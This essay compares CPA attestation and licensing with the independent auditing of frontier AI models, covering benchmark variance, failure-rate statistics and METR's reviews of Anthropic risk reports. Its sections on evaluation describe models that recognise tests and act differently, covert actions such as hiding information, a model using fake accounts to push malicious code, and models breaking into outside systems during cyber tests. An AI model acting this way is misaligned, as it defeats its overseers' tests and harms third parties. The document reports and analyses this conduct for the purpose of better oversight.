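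A legislature could define acceptable risk, and an auditor could then presume that the definition was suitable unless there were signs that it wasn't. The House discussion draft of June 2026 defined a risk as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. An auditor using that definition would know what to compare but would have no common scale for deaths and scientific discoveries. Two auditors would probably still disagree, which would make the presumption hard to sustain.

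A numerical limit would be better. Suppose a law said that a model must not raise the chance of an attack killing a thousand people by more than one in a hundred thousand per year. Readers could understand that criterion, and auditors would know what to look for. But the engagement would fail for lack of evidence. There is no record of such attacks from which to estimate so small a probability, and the answer would depend on what attackers chose to do. The IAASB expects less objective evidence about the future than about the past, and accepts that evidence is usually "persuasive rather than conclusive". But an auditor must still expect to find enough evidence to support the conclusion.

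It is also doubtful whether the subject matter is appropriate, because the risk from a model changes with the safeguards around it, the people allowed to use it and the tools connected to it. An auditor could narrow the subject matter by naming a version and a form of release, but the opinion might then be out of date within weeks.

Experts can still say what they think about Lark 4. An evaluation lab might write, "We have read Larkfield's evidence and, on balance, we believe the risk is low." That could be the most useful sentence anyone publishes about the model, and readers should weigh it by the lab's reasoning and record, as they would a doctor's second opinion. But it is an expert's judgement rather than an attestation, because two competent labs could read the same evidence and disagree without either making a mistake.

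### Estimates and going concern in financial audits

An accountant might fairly object that this holds AI to a stricter standard than accounting, since financial statements contain many estimates. A bank reports how much it expects to lose on loans that borrowers are still repaying, and an auditor signs an opinion on the total. Auditors also consider whether a company is a going concern, meaning that it can stay in business, which is a judgement about the future.

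Auditors already assess whether a company is a going concern, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule out an opinion. But "going concern" has a much narrower meaning than "safe". Under American accounting rules, the test is whether the company will probably be unable to pay its debts as they fall due within a year after it issues its statements. This defines the event, the period and the required likelihood. The auditor can look at cash, loan agreements and orders, and has seen many other companies fail. The audit report includes a warning if substantial doubt remains, but the absence of a warning doesn't guarantee that the company will survive.

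CPAs have refused to sign a closely related opinion. Lenders sometimes ask them to confirm that a borrower is solvent, or that a new loan won't make it insolvent. Under an interpretation of AT-C 105, listed in the contents of O'Reilly's *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements*, CPAs should not give this assurance. Solvency is a legal concept whose definition varies between statutes, so it doesn't provide suitable criteria. This is true even though CPAs know a great deal about whether companies can pay their debts. Similarly, greater skill at testing models would not by itself make "unacceptable catastrophic risk" a suitable criterion.

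Financial forecasts are a better model for AI. Under AT-C 305, a CPA may examine a company's forecast and give an opinion that the assumptions are suitably supported and provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. The CPA also warns in the report that actual results will usually differ from the forecast. An auditor of Larkfield's risk assessment might one day write a similar opinion: "In our opinion, the assumptions listed in Larkfield's risk assessment are suitably supported and provide a reasonable basis for its conclusions."

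Readers would learn much more from this than from a compliance opinion, and the auditor would not have to decide how much risk society should accept. It isn't available yet, because the AICPA has guidelines on what a financial forecast must contain but there is no agreed equivalent for a catastrophic risk assessment. The evidence would also be weaker. A factory can support its sales forecast with ten years of sales, whereas Larkfield would have to defend an assumption about how much a model helps a novice make a toxin. Still, this is probably the most promising place to start if the profession wants to move towards safety opinions.

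### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union already demands reasonable assurance against some very loose criteria. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission's rules for these audits, adopted in October 2023, require reasonable assurance on each obligation.

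Some of the obligations are easy to check, such as giving users a point of contact. Others resemble the third engagement. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, which include harm to civic discourse. When the first audits began, no recognised body had settled how an auditor should tell an effective measure from an ineffective one. The Commission's rules require the platform to give the auditor its own benchmarks for monitoring compliance. The benchmarks are useful evidence, but relying on them lets the audited company influence the standard for its own audit.

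The act requires auditors to have independence, technical competence and proven expertise in risk management, but they don't have to be accountants. Accounting firms still took many of the first engagements, with EY auditing Google and Meta and KPMG auditing TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and the Wikimedia Foundation chose Holistic AI, which specialises in assessing AI systems, to audit Wikipedia. The first reports appeared in late November 2024.

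An auditor may reach a positive conclusion, a positive conclusion with comments or a negative conclusion on each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Overall opinions are therefore of little use for comparing platforms, since failing a minor obligation can produce the same opinion as failing the most important one. Several platforms received negative overall opinions in the first round, and auditors declined to reach conclusions on some obligations. These refusals are harder to interpret, because unclear criteria, missing records or an open investigation by the Commission can each cause one.

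Even a rough European audit can force a platform to answer specific criticisms, because a platform that receives recommendations must publish a response explaining what it will do or why it won't act. An early AI audit could do the same. But the European rules asked auditors to give the same level of assurance on vague duties as on precise ones. An American state could avoid this by requiring reasonable assurance only on promises that someone can check, and a written account of the evidence on everything else.

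### Candidate criteria in 2026

*A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article by an AICPA writer, presents CPAs as natural evaluators of AI systems but says that no comprehensive framework for auditing AI exists. Danielle Supkis Cheek, a CPA at the software company Caseware, describes the stage before an engagement as "scope negotiation", in which the vendor works out which risks it wants to control and so helps determine the criteria. This is a poor way to choose criteria for catastrophic risk, because the people at risk aren't in the negotiation, though it may work for a recruitment tool whose buyers can ask for something different.

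The best-established candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and risk assessments through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. An outside body can certify that a company meets these requirements. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifying bodies, including the competence of their auditors. Together the two standards somewhat resemble a licensing system for organisations. A certificate would show that Larkfield has a proper process for deciding which risks to accept, but Larkfield would still make those decisions itself.

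The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and has no pass mark. NIST's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, AI 800-1, deals more directly with frontier risk, but it leaves developers to define the level of risk they consider unacceptable. Richard Jackson of EY told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors consult frameworks such as NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001 but have to supplement them, because errors that are acceptable in a tool that books holidays would be unacceptable in one used in heart surgery.

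The AICPA's recent work has mostly addressed problems other than AI safety. In October 2026 it proposed an update to the criteria for SOC 2 reports, with comments open until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI, according to its announcement for a webcast, *The future of SOC reporting*. The new criteria could well help an auditor examine who has access to Lark 4's weights, but SOC 2 concerns matters such as security and privacy, and a secure model may still be dangerous.

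The same month, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a joint certification that reviews the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A company choosing a customer service agent may find that valuable, but business risk is a different subject from the risk that a frontier model helps to cause a mass killing. The AICPA's new practice aid on AI is less relevant here, because it helps auditors of financial statements deal with their clients' use of AI and their own (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

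If the AICPA adopts its proposed revisions to AT-C 105 and 205 as planned, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029. Illinois's audits start in 2028, so CPAs will probably conduct the first of them under the existing text. This shouldn't matter much, because the proposals add sections on sustainability reports but none on AI.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, who know frontier models well, proposed four AI Assurance Levels. These range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on what the company provides, to AAL-4, continuous checking that could rule out significant deception by the developer. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2, which requires more access to confidential information and a wider view of the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say AAL-3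 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

These levels would improve on the accountants' two grades of assurance in some ways. They show readers how much an auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. An opinion on Lark 4, for example, might expire when Larkfield changed the model's safeguards. A CPA's opinion usually covers a fixed date or period, and readers must work out whether it still applies.

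An assurance level measures confidence in a conclusion, but it doesn't specify what the conclusion is about. According to the paper, companies also need a meaningful set of safety and security standards that auditors can check them against.

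## What model evaluations can establish today

Agreed standards would not help an auditor much if two competent teams could test the same model and get different answers. Hospital laboratories routinely check for this problem. An organiser sends identical blood samples to many laboratories and compares the results, and any laboratory whose result is far off has to find out why. A practice is settled when competent teams reach similar conclusions about the same thing, know roughly how often they are wrong and agree on how to do the work. Some parts of model evaluation are already close to meeting these conditions, but the parts that bear most directly on catastrophic risk are not, as evaluators often acknowledge.

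### How much the set-up changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it. That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and on the standard set-up it scored 70.3%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

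Neither figure is a mistake. The set-up includes the software that passes each game to the model and turns its answers into moves, and people who use a model for real work also choose such software. But if Larkfield had promised stronger safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on some test, and the gap were as large as Astra's, whoever configured the test would decide whether Lark 4 needed them.

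Much smaller choices also affect results. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues repeatedly asked two OpenAI models the same difficult science questions. Politeness towards the model unpredictably improved its answers to some questions and worsened its answers to others. Results also depended heavily on whether passing meant answering a question correctly every time or only more than half the time. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic's engineers changed only the computing resources available during a coding test, and the score moved by six percentage points, which is often more than the gap between leading models.

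An evaluator's effort to draw out a model's abilities, known as elicitation, can matter more than any of these. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute built two imitation networks for models to attack and varied how many tokens, or short chunks of text, a model could use. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which an attacker with enough money could do without special skill, improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

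A test of a dangerous ability shows the minimum a model can do. If Lark 4 solves 44% of a set of laboratory problems, a more determined evaluator might get it to solve 60%. To say that the model cannot do better, an auditor would need reason to think the evaluator had tried hard enough, and the profession has no agreed rule for how much effort is enough.

Outside evaluators often stop because their time runs out. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR called the result a preliminary assessment, which seems fair. A team with six months and its own test results might have reached the same conclusions, but there is no record of how often quick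 and slow assessments differ.

METR's widely quoted "time horizon" comes with an error estimate. It measures how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, stood by the core results but warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. He or she also noted that a long time horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for that long.

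Even a wide interval may leave out some of the error. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% (64) of the tasks in the collection that supplied much of METR's original benchmark have public solutions, so models may have seen the answers in training. It isn't clear how many of those 64 are among the 97 tasks that METR used. If many are, the scores may be too high, and repeating the tests would not reveal the error.

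### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. Its test results may then not show how it usually behaves, just as an announced inspection may not show how clean a restaurant kitchen usually is.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues tried to measure how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that given a random test transcript and a random real one, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the people in the study scored 0.92. Models have become far more capable since then.

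Developers also count how often a model writes that it suspects a test. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that this happened in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests. The model may recognise tests more often than that, since it need not write down everything that affects its behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity they associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

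There is good evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But their experiments also showed that the models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

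By early 2026 the problem had stopped at least one evaluator from reaching a conclusion. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research saw no flagrant misalignment in its preliminary testing, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment, much as an accountant who couldn't get enough evidence would decline to give an opinion.

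METR (2026) went further in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the same model, Opus 4.6, would sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk was very low, although it called several of the supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to catch a misaligned model, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests. In agreeing with the overall conclusion, METR gave weight to the model's weeks of use without a major incident. Evidence from real use avoids much of the problem with staged tests, but it arrives only after release, too late for a safety opinion to inform the release decision.

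During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Better training should also make the models safer in ordinary use, whereas awareness of the test might improve only their test results.

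A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) re-examines break-ins by the company's models at outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Labelling something a test may therefore make a model less careful, so an evaluator can't assume that a model always behaves best when tested.

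### What a clean set of runs supports

Suppose an evaluation lab gives 300 dangerous requests to Lark 4 with its safeguards on, and Lark 4 refuses all of them. The lab can work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

If Lark 4 fails each run independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving for p gives roughly −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 runs, and a model that failed more often would have a smaller chance.

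Small risks need far more testing. To support a bound of 1 in 100,000, the lab would need about 300,000 clean runs. A single failure would raise that to about 474,000, because the bound after one failure is about 4.74/n, where n is the number of runs. Even a bound of 1 in 100,000 might not reassure anyone, because if Lark 4 failed at that rate, it would fail about 100 times in ten million requests of the relevant kind.

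Automated tests can run in parallel, so a large developer could probably do this many runs for short tasks. But the calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and represent the conditions in which people will use the model, and neither assumption holds for AI models.

Runs are often not independent, because evaluators tend to reuse material. The lab's 300 runs might consist of 30 attempts at each of ten scenarios, and a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike those attempts are. With m at 30 and ρ at 0.2, the 300 runs count as about 44 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 7%. If attempts at the same scenario always turn out the same way, the lab has only ten independent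 observations of Lark 4, and the bound is about 26%.

More scenarios would help with that, but they would do less to make the tests representative of real use. Suppose that Lark 4 recognises 90% of tests and never fails those, but fails in 2% of the runs that it takes for real use. Its failure rate in testing would be a tenth of 2%, or 0.2%, and it would have about a 55% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If it did, the lab would report that the failure rate was probably below 1%, although in real use it would be 2%. If Lark 4 recognised every test, even a million runs without a failure would provide no evidence of how it behaved in real use.

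The lab may learn from a random sample of requests how Lark 4 treats typical users, but someone who wants a weapon doesn't send typical requests. He tries one wording after another until something works, then reuses it and shares it with others. One successful wording among millions would hardly affect the average failure rate, yet it might be all he needs. To judge safeguards, it is often more useful to know how long skilled people spent trying to break them and what they found.

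The lab also has to notice the failures. If its graders catch only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean runs doubles to 2%. The Anthropic search that found the first three break-ins missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, and a fourth incident turned up there in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The wider search is reassuring, but evaluators still need to measure how often a reviewer like Claude misses incidents.

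### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also use evidence other than failure counts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines test results with arguments about how the company trains, uses and monitors its models. One part covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, mainly in Claude Mythos 5 and a model the company calls Model 2. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July.

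Anthropic's argument had eight main claims. The company thought the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It expected little harm from the misalignment it already knew about, and thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe misalignment affecting the models' behaviour everywhere. Misalignment that appeared only in certain situations was harder to rule out, but Anthropic expected little harm from that too. It thought its safeguards were likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affected a model's behaviour everywhere. It also claimed that it had considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment was low.

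Evaluation awareness could weaken the evidence for several of these claims. To support the claim about hidden misalignment, Anthropic cited its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it had trained these models, and its alignment tests. It acknowledged, as one of the report's limitations, that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

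METR published its view in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. The reviewers did not change any of their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

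Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Developers work hard to remove those limits, so this reason might not apply to the next model, even if Anthropic trained and monitored it in the same way.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

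Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in July, but they seriously doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected the danger if there had been one. Their review therefore offers some reassurance to someone who only wants to know whether a catastrophe was likely. It offers much less to an auditor, who has to know that the methods would detect a danger. The review was an informed opinion on a document and shouldn't be treated as an audit, whether favorable or unfavorable. A deeper investigation might have found safeguards that were better or worse than the document described.

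METR had much deeper access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI would dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even with substantial confidential data, a competent outside team could not confirm whether the models had crossed the threshold.

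METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. They were uncertain because the science of interpreting such evidence isn't yet good enough, not because of incompetence or bad faith. Outsiders can't easily help, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work.

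These reviews can still improve a developer's case. In May, METR (2026) thought the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR wrote an updated review to account for them. Similarly, CPAs often ask an audit client to correct its financial statements before they sign an opinion.

METR and Anthropic have agreed several times that risks were low, but METR drew much of its evidence from Anthropic. Where they relied on the same evidence, their agreement shows that they interpret it in the same way. They could both be wrong if that evidence was faulty, just as two doctors could both misdiagnose a patient using an X-ray from a faulty machine.

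Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark reflects a well-behaved model or training that taught it to do well on such benchmarks. Companies' claims about the subject are mostly too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra would rather outside teams investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the developers. The redactions in November show how difficult publishing evidence can be, even for a team that wants to do it.

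### Work that is stable enough to standardise

Cotra's criticism is about loss of control, and it applies less strongly to other risks. A good cybersecurity test has a result that anyone can check, such as whether the model reached a protected file. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network divides an attack into 32 steps, so evaluators can also measure partial success. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Another competent team using the same network, model versions and budget should get similar averages.

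The test is quickly becoming too easy, though. The institute reported in April 2026 that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. Instead of specifying this one network, it would be better to standardise the rules for building and running such a test, including the budget, the tools and the number of attempts. A technical body would then replace the network when it became too easy.

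Evaluators could standardise containment as well. The same evaluation partner built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's incidents. Checking for an unintended internet connection before a test starts requires no theory of misalignment, and an inspector could verify that a lab does it every time.

Reporting practices are already becoming more consistent. In its summary of its work on Mythos 5.1, METR disclosed how many days of access it had, that Anthropic paid nothing for the work and that Anthropic could edit the text. In later reviews, METR has stated what Anthropic had the right to redact and whether the redactions affected its findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, includes a similar statement. A regulator could now require every evaluator to report the same information,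 along with the model version, the set-up and the number of runs. Someone else could then check each item against contracts and test records. Reporting the set-up would also prevent confusion over figures such as the 100% and 70.3% for Astra, which came from different set-ups.

Security controls may be the easiest part to hand to conventional auditors, who already test whether a company removes former employees' access and whether an outsider can break in. They can check who has access to Lark 4's weights without understanding how the model works. They would still need specialists, because model weights are unusually valuable and the attackers may include foreign governments.

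It might even be possible to measure error rates for the hardest work. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and gave it to four teams without telling them what the aim was. The three teams that found it had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only the access of an ordinary customer. The exercise is similar to testing hospital laboratories by sending them all the same blood sample. Four teams and one model are far too few to give an error rate, and an aim that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that nobody intended. Still, an organiser could repeat the exercise every year with new models and publish how many planted problems each evaluator found.

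## Examinations, continuing education and lapse as tests of competence

An annual exercise with planted problems would test evaluators' ability to find them. State accountancy boards instead rely mostly on documentary evidence of a degree, examination results, work experience and, in later years, hours of training. New York created the CPA title in 1896, so there has been plenty of time to learn how well such evidence shows competence.

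### How someone becomes a CPA

Under the UAA, a candidate needs a bachelor's degree with a concentration in accounting before sitting the Uniform CPA Examination, which every state uses. The examination has four papers of four hours each. Everyone takes papers on auditing, financial reporting, and tax and regulation, then chooses a fourth on business reporting, information systems or tax planning. Candidates answer multiple-choice questions and work through simulated tasks, such as correcting a draft using a set of client documents. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Balance Sheet of Barriers Part 2* (2026), requirements across 51 jurisdictions range from 120 to 150 college credits before the examination, and from four to six examinations.

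Candidates must also have good moral character, which AICPA and NASBA define narrowly as a propensity to serve people fairly, honestly and openly. A board can reject someone on this ground only if it has clear and convincing evidence and the fault is substantially connected to a CPA's work.

The UAA also requires one year of experience from a candidate who has a master's degree or 30 credits beyond the bachelor's, and two years from a candidate with only a bachelor's degree. Almost any job that uses accounting, tax or consulting skills counts, whether in government, industry, a university or public practice. A licensed CPA must verify the experience but need not have supervised it. Someone can therefore become a CPA after two years in a company's tax department without ever working on an audit, which is why states and professional standards set further requirements for people who sign attest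 reports.

The two-year route is new. For decades most states required 150 credits, which usually meant a fifth year at university. Ohio became the first state to pass a law allowing an alternative in January 2025, and by June 10, 2026 about 42 states and Puerto Rico had adopted one, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025). Missouri's governor signed a bill in July that took effect on August 28 (Hagy, *Missouri signs CPA pathway bills into law*, 2026). The mayor of Washington, D.C. signed another in August, subject to a 30-day review by Congress (Hagy, *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*). Most of these laws keep the 150-credit route open as well.

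Legislators acted mainly because firms couldn't find enough accountants. CFO Dive interviewed six candidates in May 2026. One feared the change would lower the quality of assurance work, while another said three months of an internship had taught him as much as a year of classes.

### What the fifth year of study achieved

States adopted the 150-credit rule at different times, beginning with Florida in the 1980s, so John Barrios could compare candidates who faced the rule with candidates who didn't. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022), he found that requiring the extra year of study reduced the number of people entering the profession and kept out strong candidates as well as weak ones. He found no sign in their careers that the CPAs who qualified under the rule were better. They left public accounting at about the same rate as other CPAs, and they wrote no better.

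The study is strong evidence against the fifth year but much weaker evidence about the examination, because the CPAs in both groups had passed it. The measures of quality are also limited, since a career history may not show that someone missed a fraud, and a bad audit often does no visible harm unless the client collapses.

Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas studied licensing much more broadly in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), using occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing an occupation raised its wages by about 15% and cut employment in it by about 29%. They also estimated that customers' greater willingness to pay for licensed workers offset roughly 80% of the wage increase, but that workers and consumers still had a net loss of about 12% of the total value the occupation creates. The results were better for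 occupations that most states license, perhaps because licensing does the most good there.

These averages are a poor guide to what would happen with AI evaluators. The occupations in the study employ thousands of people and seldom expose strangers to catastrophe, so both the harm from a shortage and the benefit of excluding an incompetent person could be larger in AI. But the two studies give reason to ask what each entry requirement would detect. A statute could easily require a master's degree in machine learning, but that would exclude some of the best security testers in the field.

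### What a CPA must do to keep the licence

AICPA and NASBA treat a new CPA as competent on the day of licensing and expect further learning after that. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Continuing Professional Education* requires a licensed CPA to complete 120 hours of continuing education every three years, including at least four on professional ethics. The Illinois CPA Society's *Licensing and Practice Requirements* also lists an hour on preventing sexual harassment. Fifty minutes count as an hour, surplus hours don't carry over, and new CPAs need no hours for their first renewal.

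Illinois accepts 20 fields of study for continuing education, including auditing, statistics and information technology, but also marketing, production and, for up to 24 hours, personal development. A CPA can earn up to 60 hours by teaching, 30 by writing articles or books and 10 by professional reading. Apart from the ethics and harassment courses, CPAs choose what they study, so one who signs audits all year could renew the licence without studying auditing. The profession's standards would still forbid CPAs from taking on work beyond their competence.

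CPAs mostly prove their continuing education by showing that they attended. A lecture earns credit with only the organiser's certificate, while a CPA who studies alone from videos or books has to pass a test. CPAs must keep these records for six years, and the state may audit them.

Paul Dvorak, an imaginary CPA in Illinois, has completed 70 of his 120 hours of continuing education as his renewal date approaches. If he has been seriously ill, he can ask for an extreme hardship waiver before that date, and he remains in good standing until the state decides. Full-time military service also counts as extreme hardship, but a busy year at work probably doesn't.

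Paul might choose inactive status instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Inactive status* allows this if his licence is active and free of disciplinary restrictions, and it excuses him from fees and training until he wants to return. He may not sign an audit or a review, but he may put "CPA (inactive)" on his card if he performs no accountancy activities. He may also volunteer on a charity's board, provided he tells the board about his status and doesn't act as the financial expert on its audit committee.

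Accountancy activities in Illinois include tax and bookkeeping services offered under the CPA title, so Paul couldn't advertise tax returns as a "CPA (inactive)". His unlicensed neighbour may prepare them for anyone, however, and Paul could probably do so too if he dropped the title.

If Paul does nothing, his licence expires. He then can't even call himself "CPA (inactive)", a title the statute allows only to people who have elected that status. He could probably still tell a client, "I held a CPA licence until last year," because that is true and doesn't suggest he holds one now. But he could not sign an audit opinion, however well he remembered the work.

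A lapsed licence is fairly easy to restore. Under the Illinois Administrative Code's *Restoration*, as it stood in September 2024, Paul can restore a licence that has been expired or inactive for less than five years by paying a fee and proving that he completed the required hours in the previous three years. After five years or more he must also give some evidence of fitness, which can be a letter from an employer, co-worker or client verifying his employment, but he doesn't have to sit the examination again. A CPA who passed it in 1995 and stopped practising in 2010 could therefore regain a licence today with a fee, recent courses and a letter.

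Texas is stricter. CPAs there renew every year by the end of their birth month (Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, *License Renewal*) and need at least 20 of their 120 continuing education hours each year (Texas Administrative Code). The board may revoke a CPA's certificate if it has suspended their licence for three consecutive years over missing hours, and they then cannot be reinstated for at least 12 months (Texas Administrative Code, *Mandatory Continuing Professional Education*). Three years without renewing can also lead to revocation (Texas Administrative Code, *License Expiration*).

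| Status | How it arises | What the person may still say and sign | How to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive (Illinois) | The CPA elects it while in good standing | "CPA (inactive)"; no attest reports | Renewal fee and recent training |
| Retired (UAA, with the Texas route back) | An inactive CPA aged 55 or over chooses the word | "Retired" beside the title; some unpaid work, such as volunteer tax preparation; no attest reports | In Texas, a new renewal notice and the training due since retirement |
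| Lapsed or expired (Illinois) | The CPA fails to renew | No current CPA title; no attest reports | Fee and recent training, plus evidence of fitness after five years |
| Revoked for missed training (Texas) | The board takes the certificate away | No practice of public accounting | No reinstatement for at least 12 months |

Only revocation is always a decision against the person, and it can follow missed courses as well as fraud. The names of licence statuses can also mislead. One of the 15 that the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy explains to the public is "probated revocation", which still allows a CPA to practise on conditions. A register of AI evaluators should show in plain words whether someone may sign, the reason if they may not, and when they last did the work.

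### An examination for AI evaluators

*Going pro?*, a study of AI assurance published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, offers a starting point for an exam syllabus. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, including model evaluators, who agreed that assurance work takes technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. The interviewees disagreed about how to apply these skills and how much of each a practitioner needs. Fifteen people can't represent a whole field, but an examiner would face the same disagreement when deciding how many marks to give each subject.

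Suppose a state wanted a written exam for Larkfield's auditors. One question might be, "The model had no failures in 300 runs, thirty for each of ten scenarios. What failure rates remain plausible, and what else would you need to know?" The mathematics will be the same in twenty years. Another might be, "Larkfield retrained the model after the weapons tests. Which results may you still rely on?" A good answer would depend on what the retraining changed, and that reasoning should also stay valid for many years.

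A third question might ask which technique would most improve the model's score in a simulated cyberattack. The right answer could change after examiners wrote the question and before candidates answered it. The CPA examination is slow to change. AICPA and NASBA approved its present structure in 2020, and the first candidates sat it in January 2024. A new accounting or auditing standard normally can't appear in the questions until at least six months after it is published. This delay is fair to candidates, who need time to study, but an AI examination run in the same way would test them on the previous generation of attacks.

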